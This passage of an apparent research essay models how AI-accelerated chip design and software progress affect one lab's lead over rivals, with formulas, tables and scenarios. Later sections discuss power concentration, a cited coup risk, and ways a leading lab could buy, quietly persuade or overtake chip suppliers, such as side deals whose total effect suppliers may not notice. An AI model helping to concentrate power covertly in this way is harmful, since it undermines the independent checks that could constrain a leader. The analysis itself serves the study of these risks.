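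If in-house chips grew to four fifths of the lab's spending, the saving would be $8 billion, and the lab would need the equivalent of two thirds of that revenue. So a lab has good reason to sell its tools when it has few chips of its own, but earns more by keeping them when it has a large fleet. A lab could also sell only to companies that don't compete with it, such as phone or car makers. A lab that cared more about its lead than its profits would keep the tools even if selling them earned more, because it would count every gain by a rival as a loss.

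Customers might also copy a design agent by training their own model on its answers. Nusca reports that Anthropic accused Alibaba of trying to copy Claude this way, using almost 25,000 accounts to collect 28.8 million exchanges. A company selling chip design AI could reduce this risk by delivering finished designs instead of giving customers access to the agent.

OpenAI is keeping its chip to itself for now, and it hasn't announced a chip design service. Ho told Lorica (2026), in *Inside OpenAI's First Chip*, that the project began when the company's leaders decided that infrastructure would be a "key differentiator", which gives OpenAI a reason not to share it. But OpenAI has also said that faster chip design could lower the cost of computing across the industry. Other companies have already approached OpenAI to find out how it designed Jalapeño so fast, according to Roach (2026) in *'This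 is how AI should be used'*.

Ricursive Intelligence, which Goldie and Mirhoseini founded in 2025, plans to sell to other companies because it has no large fleet of chips to protect. Its first customers would be companies that already design chips, such as Nvidia, AMD, Arm and MediaTek, which the founders named as examples. Later it wants to serve any company that runs enough AI to benefit from its own chip. Sequoia Capital's *Ricursive Intelligence* calls this a move from "fabless" companies, which own no factory, to "designless" ones. The client would choose between goals such as speed and power use, and Ricursive would deliver a design ready to manufacture.

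Ricursive Intelligence raised $300 million at a $4 billion valuation in January 2026 from investors including Nvidia's venture arm, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ricursive Intelligence nabs $300M to speed up chip design with AI* (2026). Soon after the company launched in late 2025, its founders said they hoped to release a first product within a year. Ricursive promises to keep each customer's data separate and not to train its models on it. Its customers would all get better tools without learning anything about one another's chips.

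If Ricursive or a competitor succeeds, a lab without an experienced hardware team could order a custom chip instead of spending years hiring one. It would still have to wait for the factory to make the chip. The leader would gain less by keeping its design tools secret, because its rivals could buy good ones elsewhere. If comparable tools came on the market after a year, secrecy would protect about one generation of the leader's chips.

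## When faster chip progress widens a lead and when it does not

The value of staying one chip generation ahead depends on how fast chips improve and how long rivals take to get chips as good. AI could speed up chip improvement and also help rivals catch up sooner, so faster chip design doesn't necessarily widen the leader's advantage.

### Slowing everyone and closing the gap

Slow factories limit how fast any lab can get better chips, but a delay that all labs share doesn't close the gap between them. Suppose the leader finishes a design in January and a rival finishes an equally good one in July. If TSMC takes a year to produce each in volume, the leader gets its chips the next January and the rival the next July. If TSMC took only a month, they would get them in February and August, still six months apart.

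A delay in getting chips can protect the leader even when every lab faces it. If software efficiency triples every year, a rival can make up for being six months behind in software with 1.7 times as many chips. If the rival has to wait two years for new factory capacity, the leader has that long to use its advantage, which would disappear quickly if the rival could buy the chips within a month.

The gap closes when the leader's improvements reach the rival (diffusion) or when the rival gets more of the chips (allocation). TSMC helps improvements spread by selling the same manufacturing process to all its customers, and how it divides its wafers among them affects how many chips each lab gets. The time TSMC takes to make the chips affects neither diffusion nor allocation.

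A lead of a given length matters less when progress is slow. If chip performance doubles every two years, a lab that is six months ahead has chips about 19 per cent better than its rival's. If performance doubles every six months, its chips are twice as good.

Shared limits on how capable models may become can narrow a lead. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026) that AI developers should compare their progress by how well their models predict text, and use this measure in shared safety standards. Under the proposal, as described in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026), each lab would adopt common limits and not cross one until it had become good enough at understanding and monitoring its models. The leader would reach each limit first and have to wait, which would let rivals catch up. By contrast,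 making every lab wait six months between models would leave the gap unchanged.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also wants shared measures but sees drawbacks in this one. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Anthropic warned labs could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train models. The leader might then resume with a large advantage that nobody had seen.

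The manufacturing process also limits how good a chip design can be. As the leader's designs approach that limit, the leader's gains shrink and rivals catch up, unless the leader gets a better process before they do.

### A model with two labs

A simple model shows how these times interact. Suppose chip performance improves by a factor *g* every *T* months, and a rival gets each improvement τ months after the leader. After *t* months the leader's chips have improved by *g*^(*t*/*T*) and the rival's by *g*^((*t* − τ)/*T*). Dividing one by the other gives:

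hardware edge = *g*^(τ/*T*)

If each generation doubles performance, the edge is:

| Diffusion time (τ) | New generation every 24 months | Every 12 months | Every 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 6 months | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 12 months | 1.4 | 2 | 4 |
| 24 months | 2 | 4 | 16 |

The formula does not depend on the time *t*, so if *g*, *T* and τ stay the same, the leader's chips are better by the same factor in year ten as in year one, even though both labs' chips have improved greatly. That factor grows only if τ becomes longer relative to *T* or if each generation brings a bigger gain.

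The figures are averages, because chips improve in steps. If a new generation arrives every 24 months and the diffusion time is 12 months, the leader has chips twice as good for a year, then both labs have equally good chips for a year. If a new generation arrives every six months and the diffusion time is the same, the leader is always two generations ahead.

To get the leader's whole advantage, one multiplies this edge by the other two factors:

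lead in effective compute = software ratio × ratio of chip numbers × *g*^(τ/*T*)

Suppose the leader is six months ahead in software, which gives a ratio of 1.7, and its chips are twice as good. If both labs have the same number of chips, the leader has 3.5 times as much effective compute. If the rival has twice as many chips, the lead falls to 1.7 times. The formula treats all of a lab's chips as the same generation. Including older chips would usually make the hardware edge smaller, since the two labs may have bought many of the same ones.

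A 3.5-fold lead in computing gives only a modest lead in model capability. Davidson and colleagues estimate that in recent years a jump in capability like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 took about a thousand times as much effective compute. On a logarithmic scale, 3.5 times is less than a fifth of such a jump. But the leader could also use the extra computing to run 3.5 times as many copies of a model, which might matter more if those copies do research.

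### When rivals catch up faster too

Suppose chip performance doubles every 24 months and rivals take 24 months to catch up, so the leader's chips are twice as good. AI then cuts the doubling time to 12 months. If rivals still take 24 months to catch up, the leader's advantage grows to four times. If their catch-up time also halves, the advantage stays at two times. If their catch-up time falls to six months, the advantage shrinks to 1.4 times, even though everyone's chips are improving twice as fast. Faster chip progress widens the lead only if it shortens the doubling time, *T*, by a larger proportion than the catch-up time, τ.

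A rival's diffusion time depends on how it gets its chips. If it waits to see the leader's chip and then designs something similar, it needs years. It can catch up much sooner if it runs its own chip programme in parallel. If its AI is six months behind the leader's, and equally good AI produces equally good designs, it finishes each design six months after the leader. The factory takes the same time for both, so τ is about six months, however slow the factory is. With a new generation every year, the leader's chips are on average 1.4 times as good, which raises its overall lead from the 1.7 times it gets from software alone to 2.4 times, a useful but modest gain. Anthropic's new chip team could therefore limit OpenAI's advantage even if it never learned anything about Jalapeño, but only after the years that a new programme needs.

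The leader's extra computing could also lengthen its software lead. Suppose it lets the leader do research 10 per cent faster than its rival. In a year the leader does as much as the rival would do in 13.2 months, so it gains 1.2 months. But the rival also learns from the leader's published work, products and former employees. If this closes a fifth of the gap each year, a six-month lead loses the same 1.2 months and stays at six months. A leader that did research 50 per cent faster would gain six months a year, and its lead would grow towards 30 months. The lead would grow without limit only if the leader's advantage in research speed kept increasing or rivals stopped learning from it.

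AI software is one example of how quickly rivals may catch up. Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines results from many benchmarks, began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. A late-2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a pseudonymous writer's running series on the forum LessWrong, points out that this speed-up came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025, after which Anthropic overtook OpenAI.

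nostalgebraist suspects that the cause was the same in both cases: large-scale reinforcement learning that trains models to reason. If so, the method took roughly a year to spread, or at least to have its full effect at a second lab. The more common explanation for Anthropic's speed-up is that coding agents had begun to help with its research. On either explanation, OpenAI doubled its pace and still lost the lead, which can't happen in the two-lab model because the same lab always leads.

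### If software progress is over before new chips arrive

In the most sudden scenario, AI takes over software research and finds most of the possible improvements within months. Tracking software efficiency would be the simplest way to judge whether software progress is already speeding up, but labs rarely publish enough data. The record Pachocki published is an exception, though it measures something slightly different from efficiency.

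The record gives the pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, of OpenAI's base models, which have learned to predict text but have not yet gone through reinforcement learning. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the measure with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss is the negative natural logarithm of this probability, averaged over every word or word fragment in a test set. A lower loss means better predictions.

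METR, which evaluates AI models, analysed the figures for 13 OpenAI models tested on text from OpenAI's codebase. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Equivalently, the probability that a typical model assigned to the right next token rose by about 2 per cent a year in the earlier period and 17 per cent a year in the later one.

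This doesn't mean OpenAI's software efficiency improved seven times as fast, because a lab can also lower the loss by using more computing power, and the measure leaves out reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, because most of OpenAI's progress came after pretraining. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 also had about the same loss, but capability scores of 127 and 149, according to Lorica.

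Commentators also disagree about what happened in early 2026. In *gw's Shortform*, another LessWrong series, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. OpenAI also had far more computing power available than it had been using for pretraining. On this account, the steep part of the curve is a one-time recovery. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts that, but says OpenAI admits that its test set is small.

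Broader capability indexes don't show the same break. As a possible explanation, METR hypothesized on December 5 that models may differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to the Swedish site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The loss record is good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining improved unusually fast in 2026, but it can't show whether AI caused the improvement or whether it will last.

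If the pace doubled on a logarithmic scale and stayed there, software efficiency would improve ninefold a year, and a six-month lead would be worth three times the effective compute instead of 1.7 times. If the pace really rose sevenfold and stayed there, the same lead would be worth 47 times. Lorica reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI helping to make them.

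Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, shows how such a burst of software progress might look if computing stayed roughly fixed. In the illustrative curves, software improvement either shoots upward five to eight months after AI takes over the research, or slows because new ideas become too hard to find. Even Nvidia's Rubin took about 12 months from package tape-out to volume, so a chip that taped out on the day AI took over software research would probably arrive too late to affect the burst.

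A fixed supply of computing power could also weaken the explosion, because some algorithms help much more in large training runs. Davidson illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Its old algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model, so the new algorithms seem about three times as efficient. But if the company tried the new algorithms at the 2025 scale, it might find them only 2.5 times as efficient, because the rest of the apparent gain depended on the larger training run.

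Davidson thinks companies measure their algorithms often enough that this bias is small. If it were large, software progress would stall earlier without new chips, and a lab that already had more chips would get more out of the same algorithm.

In this scenario the lead depends heavily on who already has the chips and hardly at all on the chip design loop. Davidson and colleagues expect the advantage to go to whoever owns the most AI chips and starts with the best algorithms. If software improved a thousandfold in six months, a rival six months behind would be at a thousandfold disadvantage when the leader finished, while a rival one month behind would be at about a threefold disadvantage.

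Once the leader had found most of the possible improvements, rivals could start to catch up, so even a thousandfold advantage might last only months. Whether the leader escaped its rivals would then depend on what it did in those months. Davidson and colleagues mention the risk that the project's leaders would use their AI to carry out a coup. Shared chip factories would do little to prevent a coup, because the leader would need no new chips.

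### If software stalls and chips set the pace

Software could also improve quickly at first and then slow down. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that each doubling of research brings about 1.2 doublings of software performance, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The slowdown would occur if the true figure is below 1.

Rivals' software would then nearly match the leader's, bringing the software ratio close to 1. The remaining lead would depend on the quality and number of chips. With a new generation every 24 months and a diffusion time of 12 months, the leader's chips would be 1.4 times as good, and a rival could make up for that with 41 per cent more chips. A company with a large allocation at TSMC could beat one with an excellent design but a small allocation.

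If software progress stalled, specialised chips would be less risky, because designers could be more confident that the models they designed for would still be in use when the chips arrived. This would help a lab with a good chip team, but only for a while. Nvidia could specialise too, and if all the labs ran similar models, it could sell the same specialised chip to all of them.

Davidson and colleagues describe two scenarios for AI progress. In the "gradual" scenario, progress doesn't accelerate until robots can also build chip factories. It starts at about its 2020 to 2024 pace and eventually becomes extremely fast. In the "bumpy" scenario, a software explosion first improves efficiency about a thousandfold and then slows, and better chips bring further progress only later. One lab could gain a large lead in the bumpy scenario and then lose it, since its rivals would have time to copy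 the software while everyone waited for chips.

That wait would also give governments and competitors time to react. Davidson and colleagues note that strategists have given little thought to worlds in which AI becomes much better than humans only after long delays and a lot of construction.

### If software and chips speed up together

Two loops that are too weak to accelerate alone can accelerate together. Davidson and colleagues say the loops' returns to research add up. If software had a return of 0.7 and chip technology 0.5, each would slow down alone, but their sum of 1.2 would be enough for acceleration. They also warn that the returns probably rise and fall together. For instance, if extra intelligence turned out to help little with research, every loop would be weaker.

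In the "rapid" scenario, software improves at least a millionfold over months. The resulting AI finds ways to make chips and build factories much faster, so hardware progress is already quick when software progress begins to slow. The wait for the factory, the main limit on the loop today, would then be much shorter.

The invented figures below compare this case with the others in the two-lab model. They assume that the labs have equal numbers of chips and that, except where software has stalled, the rival is six months behind in software.

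| Case | Software ratio | Hardware edge | Total lead | Share of a GPT-3 to GPT-4 jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software improves thousandfold in six months, with no new chips | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | All of it |
| Software stalls; chips double every 24 months and reach rivals in 12 | 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 5 per cent |
| Software improves thousandfold a year; chips double every 3 months and reach rivals in 6 | 32 | 4 | 126 | 70 per cent |
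| The same, but chips reach rivals in 1 month | 32 | 1.3 | 40 | 53 per cent |

Even when chip performance doubles every three months, most of the lead comes from software. Chips matter more if rivals can't get them. If new chips took 12 months to reach rivals instead of 6, the leader's hardware advantage would be 16-fold and its total lead about 500-fold. The leader would also use its extra computing power to speed up its research, so its software lead would probably grow.

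If progress became extremely fast, rivals would have to catch up within days. Davidson and colleagues think it conceivable that effective compute could eventually double about once a day, roughly a hundred times as fast as recent progress. They note that a population of fruit flies, each with a small brain, can double in about a day, though it doesn't follow that factories could produce general-purpose chips that quickly. They say it is hard to know whether chip technology could improve at such speeds. At one doubling a day, a seven-day lead like the one Yudkowsky imagined in 2013 would give the leader 128 times its rival's effective compute.

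### Who could hold the whole loop

An organisation that controls every part of the loop can more easily maintain a long diffusion time. Google comes closest to this among the leading AI developers, because it has frontier models, several generations of TPUs, a record of past designs and its own data centres. Its researchers can tell its chip designers what future models will need without revealing anything to a competitor.

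Google also supplies computing to a competitor, and it could gain by stopping. Suppose Google has 100 units of computing and rents 30 to a rival that has 70 from other sources. Google then uses 70 units and the rival uses 100. If Google kept all of its chips, it would use 100 units and the rival 70. Its computing would rise from 0.7 to about 1.4 times the rival's without better or additional chips. However, Google would lose the rental income and harm a company it partly owns, and it might have to break long contracts. Although Google controls much of the loop, it would also still depend on TSMC for wafers and on other companies for memory.

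A chip seller could cut other labs off from even more computing power. Nvidia uses most of the world's high-bandwidth memory and about half of TSMC's advanced packaging. If it kept its new chips or sold them all to one lab, the other labs would have to compete for TPUs and other alternatives. The GPUs they already owned would keep working, so the effect would build up as those GPUs aged and the favoured lab added new ones.

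Nvidia would lose most of its customers by doing this. It would also need somewhere to run the chips. A million GB300s draw 1.4 gigawatts before cooling, and most of the data centres with that much power belong to Nvidia's customers. If Nvidia couldn't run the chips, TSMC might give some of its wafers to other companies. An exclusive deal with a lab that had the best models and plenty of power would be more realistic than Nvidia doing everything itself.

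A lab with its own factory could keep manufacturing improvements away from rivals, which no TSMC customer can do. The lab would still depend on suppliers of chipmaking machines and memory, and it would start with less experience than TSMC. Elon Musk's Terafab project wouldn't give his companies this secrecy if TSMC ran the factory.

A state could control more of the loop than any company, but no state controls all of the loop's most advanced version. The United States has the leading labs, chip designers and most of the design software. Its export controls cover TSMC, so the US government can fairly easily stop a shipment to a foreign lab. Making a South Korean memory company serve one American lab first would take much more pressure, or South Korea's cooperation.

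The American government could also make American labs share their work. The diffusion time between those labs would fall almost to zero, while foreign labs might have to wait longer. This would prevent one American company from getting far ahead of the others, but it could give the government, or whoever directed the joint project, a lead over the rest of the world.

China has AI labs, chip designers, a foundry and memory makers under one government, so it could direct a larger share of its own supply chain. But that supply chain lacks EUV machines and produces fewer and worse advanced chips. Government control would help most if China could expand its chip industry quickly or find another way to make advanced chips.

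### How widely a chip-driven explosion would spread power

Davidson and colleagues argue that power would be most concentrated if software alone drove an intelligence explosion. Such an explosion would most likely happen in the United States, where most AI computing and frontier labs are, and could leave one country or even one company far ahead.

If progress also needed better chips, the owners of AI chips and algorithms would still control it directly, but semiconductor companies would gain indirect power because they could slow it down. If it also needed many more factories, then mining, construction and energy companies would have some influence too. China and the Gulf states would be more likely to play large roles, since they have strong industry or can build quickly under permissive rules. Davidson and colleagues add that authoritarian countries might have an advantage, partly because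 they may be able to save and invest more of their income. Power could therefore be spread among more countries but still be held largely by authoritarian governments.

The argument is convincing as a comparison between the scenarios. A lab that needs TSMC, SK Hynix and ASML has to keep at least those three companies willing to work with it, whereas a lab that needs only its existing chips doesn't. But a supplier can check the leader only if it understands what the leader is doing and is willing to lose money by refusing an order. TSMC has commercial reasons to want several healthy customers, but it has no duty to stop one AI lab from becoming too powerful. It may see a very large order from the leader as good business until it is too late to replace the customers it has lost.

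### Could the leader buy, persuade or overtake its suppliers?

This assumes the suppliers remain independent. A lab with a large software lead might use it to end their independence, which is a serious objection to relying on shared factories to keep the lead from widening.

The lab could try to buy a supplier. Competition authorities would probably object, and their reviews can take a long time. Nvidia agreed to buy Arm, whose processor designs most of the industry uses, in September 2020, and gave up in February 2022 after regulators in several countries opposed the deal. Trying to buy TSMC would also raise national security questions in Taiwan. A six-month software lead would end before such a review did, but a lead that kept growing might outlast it.

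Persuading suppliers would be faster. Suppose a lab buys a fifth of TSMC's wafers, and its AI finds a process change that yields 10 per cent more working chips. The lab offers TSMC the change on condition that no other customer benefits for a year. TSMC would give up the gain on the other four fifths of its wafers, so the lab would have to pay it up to four times what the improvement was worth on the lab's own wafers, which a very rich lab might do. The lab could also ask each supplier for slightly earlier deliveries in return for technical help, without mentioning its rivals, and the suppliers might not notice how much the deals added up to.

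Such deals have limits. TSMC's engineers would understand the change and know that other customers could use it. Those customers pay TSMC a great deal and would notice if one company's chips suddenly became much cheaper or more plentiful. But they might have little choice, because they have nowhere else to get as many advanced chips.

The lab could also try to overtake the suppliers by inventing a better way to make chips. Davidson and colleagues expect that anyone trying to speed up AI would start with software, then turn to chip designs that existing factories can make, and also look for ways to build factories faster. The parts of the loop with the shortest delays would produce better AI, which would help shorten the longer delays.

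This objection is the hardest to answer from experience, because no company has had AI that good. For the plan to work, the lab's software lead would have to last until its new factories produced chips. Even if AI cut the time to build a factory from three or four years to one, a six-month lead would be too short unless rivals were no longer catching up. The lab would also need existing suppliers' machines for its first factory, or time to invent replacements and test them on real wafers.

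A new factory is also hard to hide, so rivals and governments would probably learn of it months or years before it was ready. They would have much less warning of a software improvement inside a lab's existing data centres. If the leader could gain a decisive advantage from software alone, it would have no reason to build the factory until its rivals could no longer stop it.
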